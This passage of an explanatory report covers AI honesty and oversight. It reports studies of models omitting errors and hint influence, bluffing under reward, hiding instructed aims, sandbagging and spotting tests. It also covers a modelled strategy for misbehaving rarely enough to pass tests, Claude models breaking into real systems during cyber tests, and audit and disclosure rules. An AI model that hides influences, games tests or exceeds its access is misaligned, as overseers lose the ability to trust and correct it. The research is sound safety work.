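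Feng and colleagues found that inserting a paragraph break before the point where the model usually admitted failure made admissions more frequent and consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong didn't make them more consistent. Some omissions may therefore depend more on a learned format than on the model's knowledge or goals. The researchers say they can't tell whether a model that doesn't report an error failed to detect it or detected it and left it out. Smaller tests on some other model families didn't show the same large variation.

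### What stated reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They add a misleading hint to a question, see whether the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, and then look for the hint in its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues. When hints influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When training taught models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

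Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer and information from an unauthorized source. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about their own supposed earlier answers least often, 36 percent of the time. The figures depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart.

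A model that doesn't mention a hint in its final answer may still have mentioned it in its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

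When the answer left the hint out, the reasoning mentioned it 82 percent of the time, so ignorance of the hint can't explain most of these omissions. The omissions don't prove concealment, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Young's search also counted common words such as "source" and "pattern" as mentions, and these can appear for other reasons. The share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 20 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 95 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

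An overseer who can read the reasoning will therefore catch many influences that the answer omits, but not those in the 12 percent of cases where neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint. To interpret an omission, the overseer also needs to know how often that model acknowledges such influences. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests for this. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but the two companies measure and report them differently.

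### Why punishing admissions teaches silence

Overseers can make omissions more common without meaning to. Suppose an agent in training earns one point for work that appears successful and nothing for work with a known fault. It has noticed a fault that a reviewer would find only one time in five. The agent earns nothing if it admits the fault, but an average of 0.8 points if it stays silent. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, will therefore teach it to stay silent.

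The overseer could add a penalty for faults that the agent didn't admit. With a penalty of k points, silence scores 0.8 − 0.2k on average, so admitting the fault scores higher only if the penalty is more than four points. But the reviewer can't tell a hidden fault from an unnoticed one, so an honest agent that missed its mistake would be penalized too. It might learn to check its work more carefully or to confess to faults that don't exist.

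Another approach is to score the work and the report separately. The agent keeps whatever it earned for the work, regardless of what it says afterwards. It then earns a point for its report unless the reviewer finds that the report is false:

| Scoring rule | Average reward for admitting | Average reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults lose the point | 0 | 0.8 |
| Same, with a five-point fine for unadmitted faults | 0 | −0.2 |
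| Report scored separately (points for the report only) | 1 | 0.8 |

If the reviewer has any chance of finding a real fault, separate scoring rewards an agent more for admitting the fault than for omitting it. The advantage shrinks with that chance and disappears if the reviewer can check nothing. Separation matters because, in the file reviews, agents that admitted gaps missed the most planted defects. A grader that counted only the defects found would, on average, have given the most candid agents the lowest scores.

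Even with separate scoring, silence doesn't guarantee good work. An agent may think there is a 30 percent chance it made a mistake. If the reviewer is equally good at exposing missed faults and false alarms, the agent can expect a higher score by reporting no fault, because it is probably right. Silence then means only that the agent considers a fault less likely than not. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would reveal more.

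The reward for honesty can also be too generous. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether a computer program was correct or had a bug. The reward for "correct" was automatic, since no test can prove that a program has no bugs. The reward for "buggy" depended on giving an input that made the program fail. For a program with a bug, the honest answer therefore pays more on average only if:

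chance of giving a valid input × reward for "buggy" > reward for "correct"

One model gave a valid input in 73.5 percent of its attempts, so the reward for "buggy" had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct" to break even. Across tests on programs, logic problems and school mathematics, no training run above the break-even point ended with the model almost always bluffing. Runs below it generally ended that way, unless training improved the model's success rate quickly enough. But when the honest answer earned, on average, three times as much reward as the bluff, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

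Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff on logic problems. A simple statistical tool, which they had fitted to this activity before the training, could still read the true answer from it afterward. The reward had changed what the model reported without erasing the information, so the model's silence about the truth was not due to ignorance.

### Training systems to confess

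*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work from December 2025 in which OpenAI trained models to write a confession after their main answer and rewarded the confession's honesty separately from the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. The paper's own method separates reporting from the task further by putting the honest reporter in an add-on set of weights that is switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't make the main model worse at its work.

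*Spilling the Beans*, by Li and coauthors, used a simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the trained model tasks with a hidden aim, such as secretly sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that aim confidential.

Before this training, the model never admitted to a hidden aim when asked directly. Afterwards it scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It almost never admitted to an aim it didn't have, so the score implies that it admitted to about 97 percent of its hidden aims. If half of the models in a group had a hidden aim, only about 3 percent of denials would be false.

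Detecting an aim was easier than learning what it was. Further questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. The training didn't stop the model from pursuing its hidden aims. It also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, with the rate falling from 72 to 61 percent.

The researchers also trained the model on difficult questions it consistently got wrong. The benefit mostly disappeared when they taught it to admit errors it didn't believe it had made. Much of the benefit returned when they taught it to report what it believed, even though those reports were false. The method therefore seems to make a model more willing to say what it thinks, which wouldn't help it notice a mistake. The hidden aims were also written in the model's instructions, so p was close to zero. A model may be unable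 to describe an aim it picked up during training.

Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions could make them more frequent if the model still made some, but couldn't bring them back once they had disappeared entirely. They also tried penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. In a larger model, this cut silent failures from 21 to 2 percent of all failures, but false claims of success fell only from 27 to 14 percent.

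It isn't clear how far such training carries over to longer, more realistic work. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave an earlier model, o3, impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews. OpenAI may not have trained those models the same way, so this doesn't show that the method failed.

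Honesty can also lower a system's score on its main task. Casey and colleagues tried honesty training on a smaller model in the Four Bridges game, and its rate of deception was 6 percent, compared with 86 percent without the training. But it had a food room to itself in only 37 percent of games, compared with 80 percent without the training. If its developer then trained it for the highest score in the game, it would have an incentive to hide the death room again.

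## Do testable certificates serve oversight better than narrative reports?

An overseer that doubts a developer's narrative report can ask for a certificate that the model passed a standard test. Suppose a fifth of all models are unsafe, and the test fails 90 percent of unsafe models and passes 95 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 of the 200 unsafe ones and 760 of the 800 safe ones would pass. The chance that a certified model is unsafe is 20 in 780, or 2.6 percent. If the developer had only written "we consider this model safe", the chance would have stayed at 20 percent, because developers of unsafe models can write that too.

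A missing certificate is also informative if the test is quick and standard. Suppose developers show a pass if they have one and otherwise say nothing. If 5 percent of them skip the test for reasons unrelated to safety, 259 of the 1,000 models have no certificate, and 70 percent of those are unsafe. If half of them skip it, perhaps because it takes months of laboratory work, 610 models have no certificate, and only 31 percent of those are unsafe. A regulator should therefore be much more suspicious of a missing certificate when the test takes an afternoon than when it takes months.

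### How much of a safety document can readers check?

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with them, and found that only 21 percent were directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and no access to what a reader would need to repeat them.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, it rated 38.1 percent of the claims well supported, 20.1 percent unsubstantiated, and the rest in between. Safety claims were less well supported, with 26.3 percent rated well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated.

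The two audits used different documents and standards, so their headline figures don't conflict. Neither audit shows how many of the claims were false. If a developer runs a careful test but describes it in one vague sentence, its claim can be true but unverifiable, and readers can't distinguish that developer from one that ran a careless test.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Developers often release the questions used in an ordinary capability benchmark. But when they report that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, they almost never publish the testing procedure or explain where they set the danger threshold. Some of those details could help an attacker, so developers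 can't fix the problem simply by publishing more.

Certificates would remove much of the ambiguity, because a named test has a fixed procedure and standard for passing. But they require a suitable test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks producing more evidence is more urgent than verifying the claims companies make now.

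### Who issues the certificate, and who picks the test?

Developers might pay a private firm to certify their models, much as borrowers pay agencies to rate their debt. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier with no competitors. Sellers know the quality of what they sell, and the certifier can discover it. The certifier announces its fee and disclosure rule in advance, and it makes the most money by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

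To see why, suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the certifier publishes exact scores. Its fee works like the disclosure cost in the earlier model, so only developers with quality above twice the fee will pay. The most profitable fee is 0.25. Half of developers pay it, so revenue averages 0.125 across all developers.

Now suppose the certifier approves every model and reveals nothing else. Certified models average 0.5, and sceptical readers rate any developer without a certificate at 0. A certificate is therefore worth 0.5 to every developer, and the certifier can charge just under that. It earns four times as much as before, and readers learn nothing. Readers' scepticism, which forces developers to disclose in the unraveling argument, here only lets the certifier charge a high fee.

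With a stricter standard, the certifier would lose customers and couldn't charge more. When quality is evenly spread, models above any pass mark average 0.5 more than models below it, so the fee stays the same. Lizzeri's certifier has a reason to reject a product only if buyers wouldn't want it at any price.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but his model assumes that readers know how much each certifier reveals. If regulators couldn't tell strict AI auditors from lenient ones, competition might instead help developers find a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

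The certifier's independence matters less if the developer chooses an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who don't yet know their own quality, choose a test and can hide the result. It concludes that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate such a market.

Suppose readers rate a silent developer at v. A developer that finds its quality is below v can hide the result and still get v, so it gains nothing from learning how far below it fell. Above v, exact scores would help some developers and hurt others, but the average rating would be the same as if they had all shown only a pass. A developer that doesn't yet know its result can therefore expect the same rating from a pass-fail test with the pass mark at v as from the most detailed test available, and the simpler test may be cheaper.

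In the earlier example where a quarter of developers have no result, v is 1/3. Developers would choose a test with a pass mark of 1/3, and a regulator would learn only that a certified model scored between 1/3 and 1. DeMarzo and his coauthors found that a public authority could improve on the market's choice by raising the standard. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only checking a developer against tests it selected.

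### What a pass mark leaves out

A pass mark of 0.6 puts a model that scored 0.61 in the same group as one that scored 0.99. But if quality is evenly spread from 0 to 1, learning whether a model passed still removes 72 percent of the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance. And if the regulator's only decision is whether to approve models above 0.6, the exact score would never change that decision.

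The regulator needs scores when it has several decisions to make, such as how often to inspect each model. Different overseers may also need different standards. A hospital might want a score of at least 0.9, so a certificate with a pass mark of 0.6 would be little help.

Scores can also show a decline before a model fails. Suppose each new generation of models scores a little lower on a test of resistance to misuse: 0.90, then 0.80, 0.70 and 0.61. A regulator that sees only certificates gets four passes and then a sudden failure. A developer may also have less reason to keep improving a model once it has passed. An overseer can avoid both problems by requiring the score on the certificate, unless the exact score would help an attacker.

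### When models recognize the test

The 2.6 percent chance of danger in the opening example depends on unsafe models behaving the same way in tests as in use. Suppose instead that they recognize the test half the time and then always pass. Of the 200 unsafe models, 100 pass this way, and 10 of the other 100 pass without recognizing the test. The 870 certified models now include 110 unsafe ones, so a certified model has a 12.6 percent chance of being dangerous.

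An auditor would find nothing wrong with those certificates, because the developer ran the right test on the right model and reported the correct result. But the chance that a certified model is unsafe would stay below 5 percent only if unsafe models recognized the test less than about one time in nine. If they always recognized it, a certified model would be slightly more likely to be unsafe than an untested one, because a few safe models fail the test.

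A second test may not help much either. If the same 100 unsafe models recognize both tests, 101 unsafe models and 722 safe ones pass both, and the chance that a passing model is unsafe is still 12.3 percent. If no model recognized the tests and the tests' errors were independent, only 2 unsafe models would pass both, and the chance would fall to 0.3 percent.

A system doesn't need human-like intentions to behave differently in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. It also describes an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms and used test episodes to weed out those that replicated too fast. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in the tests and fast everywhere else.

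The paper models the problem with an AI coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The company releases the assistant only if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code. The assistant has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write insecure code once released. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved at random on 1 percent of tasks, passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always tell a test from a real task, it would behave well in every test, and passing would not change the odds.

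Now suppose a misaligned assistant can never tell tests from real tasks, and gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 percent chance of passing all the tests. If it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times after release. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance that an assistant is misaligned only from 50 to 27 percent. With 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would misbehave a tenth as often, so the expected number of security flaws after release would fall from ten to one. But it would be just as likely to pass, so the certificate would be no more informative.

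Kovařík and colleagues warn against applying such simple models directly. A real system might do harm that testers don't notice. It might also be unable to tell most of the time whether it is being tested, but occasionally get an input that could only occur in real use. If such inputs are common enough, its best strategy may be to behave well until it gets one, in which case it would pass any number of tests.

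Models can also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. As Kovařík and colleagues note, tests can still establish that a model has at least a certain level of ability, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks. A model that breaks into a test network has shown it can do so, but one that fails may be either unable to or holding back. This is a problem for safety certificates, because the reassuring result on a dangerous-capability test is usually that the model failed the task.

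### What narrative reports do better

A certificate covers only what the test's designer thought to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models taking cybersecurity tests gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Nobody had set out to measure this behavior. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

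Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A certificate giving the models' scores on these tests could have been accurate without mentioning the break-ins. But outsiders can't easily check a search of 481 million private transcripts.

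A narrative can also set out an argument so that readers can look for its weakest point. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic divides its case about the risk from misaligned models into eight claims, several with supporting claims of their own. Some of the claims are tentative. For example, Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company hadn't discovered. The report also lists four limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

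Narratives can include embarrassing admissions too. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses several from the same report. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and separately, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. These admissions suggest that the company wasn't reporting only good news. But it still chose which problems to describe, so the admissions don't show that the list is complete.

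### Having outsiders check the narrative

An overseer can keep the flexibility of a narrative and have someone independent verify parts of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose such rules for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. By default, researchers who claim in a paper that an advanced model is safe would have to publish everything needed to repeat their tests. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the public would get a summary and the reasons for any redactions.

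Some material may be too sensitive even for confidential review. The paper could still mention such results as background, but it couldn't use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. Withholding evidence therefore weakens a developer's case even when readers aren't sceptical enough to discount the claim themselves.

When a computer can score a test, hardware could reduce how much an auditor has to trust the developer's report. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they ran, known as an attestation. A developer could publish this record with a hash of the model, a hash of the test and the score. An auditor with access to the released model could compare its hash with the published one to confirm that the developer tested that model and not a safer variant. The record wouldn't show how many other runs the developer made, so attestation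 works best alongside advance registration. It also wouldn't prevent a model from recognizing the test.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of broader claims about a company. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that second level, auditors would see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organization. An audit conclusion would also lapse automatically once its assumptions stopped holding, for instance after the developer changed the model. An ordinary certificate needs a similar expiry rule, since a pass in March may not apply to the version customers use in June.

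### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers began giving outsiders much deeper access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or might help malicious people, so it wanted outsiders to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about the risks.

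Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material itself.

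That last right makes redactions much easier to interpret. Readers who know only that a passage is missing have to guess whether it contains a customer's name or a serious safety problem. Because METR can object publicly to a redaction it thinks is unjustified, its silence gives readers some reason to think the redaction is legitimate.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information, which could cover much more than Anthropic's preset categories. During any delay OpenAI requests, readers would also not know whether the assessors had found anything.

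The terms of publication can vary between assessments. METR published its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research speed under an agreement that let the company remove any non-public information.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold a company to account at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many such ties would disqualify a financial auditor.

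Anthropic gave up its veto in the October terms, which resolves part of this criticism. But the terms don't give METR power to stop a release, and a company that grants access voluntarily can presumably end it. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that it isn't simply a friendly reviewer, though outsiders can't tell what it might have written if it were completely independent.

Access also needs to come with expertise and good tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about the agreement and stressed the value of repeatable tests. If METR's researchers reach a judgement after months of reading internal messages, another team can't easily repeat the process. Cotra's answer is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so outside scientists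 can form their own views and judge whether the evaluators are any good.

### METR's October review

On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of the August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They had started before the new access agreement, and Anthropic still had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

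METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

These reservations are more useful to a regulator than the conclusion. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, it may not stay low for the next generation, and METR doubted that the company would notice the change. A regulator who received only a certificate stating "risk low, confirmed by METR" would have learned none of this.

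METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, but considered the evidence inadequate. A system that recorded only pass or fail would probably have shown three passes.

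The internal version of the August report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld the examples to avoid helping attackers, but without them, readers of the public version had no way to know that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

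To correct that impression, METR only had to say which way the examples had changed its mind, without publishing them. Evaluators could routinely state, for each important redaction, whether the missing material made them more or less worried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a weaker statement of this kind. It says that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

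### Which tool suits which question?

Certificates work best when the question is narrow, a good test exists and the model can't gain by behaving differently in the test. If nobody yet knows how to measure the risk, narratives work better, but they need a reader with enough access and expertise to challenge them.

| What the overseer wants to know | Most suitable evidence | What remains uncertain |
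|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run an agreed test on the released model? | Attested test run, listed in a register | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Can the model carry out a particular dangerous task? | Independent certificate that includes the score | Whether a model that failed was holding back |
| Do the safeguards stop known attacks? | Certificate that expires when the model changes | Whether they would stop new attacks |
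| Would the model behave well if it thought nobody was watching? | Narrative argument, checked by evaluators with inside access | Whether the evaluators judged the evidence correctly |
| Has anything gone wrong that nobody tested for? | Narrative report, with evaluators able to search the logs | Whether the logs and the search missed anything |

An overseer with limited time could first require certificates for the cheap, standard tests, where a missing result is most revealing. It could then reserve inside access for the questions in the last two rows, which certificates can't settle.

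Testable certificates can also cover problems first found through open-ended searches. Anthropic discovered through such a search that some of its test environments had a live internet connection. Now that developers know about the problem, an auditor could check for it before every cybersecurity test and certify that the environment is sealed.

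## Should rules require testing, disclosure or a list of what was withheld?

Lawmakers can require developers to run safety tests, publish the results or state what they have left out. These rules fix different problems. Requiring disclosure can make matters worse, because some developers will prefer not to test if they must publish whatever they find.

### Choosing not to know

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer can learn its model's score only by running a test that costs as much as 2 points are worth to it. The regulator knows the test is cheap but can't see whether the developer ran it.

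With no rule, the developer tests. If the regulator rated silent developers at 50, a developer could test in private, publish a score above 50 and hide a lower one. It would publish half the time, with an average score of 75, and get 50 otherwise. That averages 62.5, or 60.5 after paying for the test, which beats the 50 it would get without testing. The regulator can work this out, so it assumes that every developer has a score. Unraveling follows, and developers disclose every score except the worst.

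Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose any score they have, and they all comply. Silence then means a developer didn't test, so the regulator rates it at 50. A developer that tests must publish its score, which also averages 50, and it loses 2 points by testing. So nobody tests, and the regulator learns nothing. A fifth of the models would have scored below 20, but neither the regulator nor the developers know which ones.

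| Rule | Does the developer test? | Rating of a silent developer | Average rating, less the cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes | 0 | 48 |
| Duty to disclose any score | No | 50 | 50 |
| Duty to test, with voluntary disclosure | Yes | 0 | 48 |

Matthews and Postlewaite made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Shavell, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), added that less testing isn't always a loss. If a test only changes a product's price, society saves money when sellers skip it. Safety tests are different because someone can use the result to fix the model or delay its release.

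A developer also has more reason to test when it can use the result itself. If testing let it repair faults worth 3 points on average, it would test even under a disclosure duty, because it would end up with 51 points instead of 50. So the duty most discourages tests that are useful mainly to outsiders. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may be one of these, since a bad result brings the developer extra work and scrutiny but few extra customers.

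In the table, a duty to test achieves no more than having no rule, because the test deducts few points. If it deducted 15 points, private testing would no longer be worthwhile when silence earns 50, and there would be an equilibrium in which nobody tests. A duty to test rules that out. It doesn't need a disclosure duty as well if readers are sceptical, but the laboratory experiments suggest they often aren't.

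### When larger penalties mean less disclosure

A disclosure duty also needs enforcement, because a developer that tested and disliked the result can claim that it never tested. But heavier penalties for hiding results can reduce disclosure, as Dye (2015) found in a wide range of cases in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*. The paper adds penalties to Dye's earlier model of senders that may have no evidence. In the model, an investigator sometimes discovers that a seller hid an estimate of an asset's value, and the seller must then pay the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment.

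Suppose that hiding an estimate leads a buyer to overpay by $100, that investigators catch one seller in four, and that damages are twice the overpayment. The seller expects to pay $50 in damages, so it still gains $50 by staying silent. If the overpayment were $10, it would still gain $5. Damages at this rate halve the gain from silence, whatever the size of the overpayment, so staying silent remains profitable.

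Buyers also know that they may receive damages, so they will pay more for an asset when the seller says nothing, which makes silence more attractive. In the earlier example where a quarter of developers have no result, a third of the rest hide theirs when there are no damages. That share would rise to 39 percent if expected damages were half the overpayment, and to 47 percent if they were nine-tenths of it. Hiding a bad result loses money only when expected damages exceed the overpayment.

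This result depends on buyers receiving damages in proportion to their losses. A fixed fine paid to the state gives readers no reason to think better of silence. If the expected fine were worth 0.1 on the quality scale, the share of informed developers hiding results would fall from 33 to 24 percent. The American laws described below use fines paid to the state, so Dye's warning doesn't apply to them directly. Their fines may be too small, since a million dollars is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to pay it.

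### Testing in stages

A regulator could instead decide how much testing a model needs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its product might do to people who don't use it. The regulator can't observe the developer's expectations.

Charging the developer for whatever harm occurs doesn't solve this. Suppose a system earns $6 per user, and society expects it to do $10 of harm per user while the developer expects $1. The developer expects to keep $5 per user after paying for the damage, so it releases the system. A tax set in advance, based on the expected harm, can correct the decision about full release, but it may lead to too much experimentation beforehand.

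Guerreiro and his coauthors propose regulating AI systems in two stages. The regulator first approves the system or requires a trial of a set size, which could include hiring experts to look for weaknesses. After a trial, the regulator uses the findings to permit full release or withdraw the system. In their model this produces the best outcome for society, whatever the developer believes. Financial regulators already do something similar with "sandboxes", in which firms try new products on a limited group of customers.

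The scheme solves the problem of chosen ignorance, because a developer can't avoid a trial that the regulator has ordered. But the model assumes that everyone sees the trial's results, so the developer can't hide them. A real regulator would have to watch the trial or control the records. The model also assumes that a release is reversible. A regulator can't recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights, and a recall can't undo any catastrophe that has already happened during the trial.

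### What four sets of rules require

None of the three American state laws on advanced AI requires a regulator's approval before release. California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start in 2028. Most duties in all three laws apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

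The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to comply, but developers may choose another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start to enforce the rules by demanding information or access to models, or by recalling models.

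| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test? | As its own framework promises | As its own framework promises | As its own framework promises | Yes, throughout the model's life |
| Who gets the results? | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | Mainly the EU's AI Office |
| Public list of every test run? | No | No | No | No |
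| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit? | No | No | Yearly from 2028 | Outside evaluations, with exceptions |

The state laws leave the choice of tests to the developer. Each company must follow its own framework and, when it releases a model, summarize the assessments it made under that framework and their results. Skipping a test breaks the law only if the company had promised to run it.

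Developers can therefore choose to remain ignorant when they write the framework. A vague promise doesn't expose them to a fine the way a precise one does. New York requires somewhat more, because its frameworks must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, though a company can still describe a weak procedure in detail.

### What silence means under each law

Suppose a Californian developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can evade monitoring, but its report on a new model doesn't mention this test. The developer has either skipped a test it was legally bound to run or left a required result out of its summary. Both are violations, so a reader should be much more suspicious of the omission than before the law existed. If the framework never mentioned such a test, a reader can infer about as much from the omission as before the law.

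A developer can also comply with a vague summary, since the law doesn't require it to publish scores.

The same reasoning applies in New York, but the office that administers the law there can also add reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require a list of tests without new legislation.

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days.

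If a competent auditor finds no departures from the developer's framework, readers can be fairly sure that the promised tests took place, so a missing result becomes much more suspicious. But the audit is annual, so customers could use a new model for most of a year before anyone checks its tests. The audit also covers only whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework included the right tests.

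In Europe, the regulator can infer more from a missing result than the public can. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, explains that developers who sign the Code must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market. Since these developers have to evaluate their models, the office can treat a missing evaluation as a bad sign and ask for it. The public sees much less of this material and can conclude very little from a missing result. Reporting to one regulator also avoids some of the drawbacks of publication, which should make developers more willing to share bad results.

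Incident reports can reveal problems that no developer chose to test for. But the state laws define a critical incident narrowly. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, the developer would have to report the break-in only if the agent caused injury or catastrophic damage, or deceived its own developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, and the public gets an annual summary without names. So if a company publicly discloses no incidents, readers can't tell whether it had any.

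### Redactions and whistleblowers

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so an official or a court may be able to see it later.

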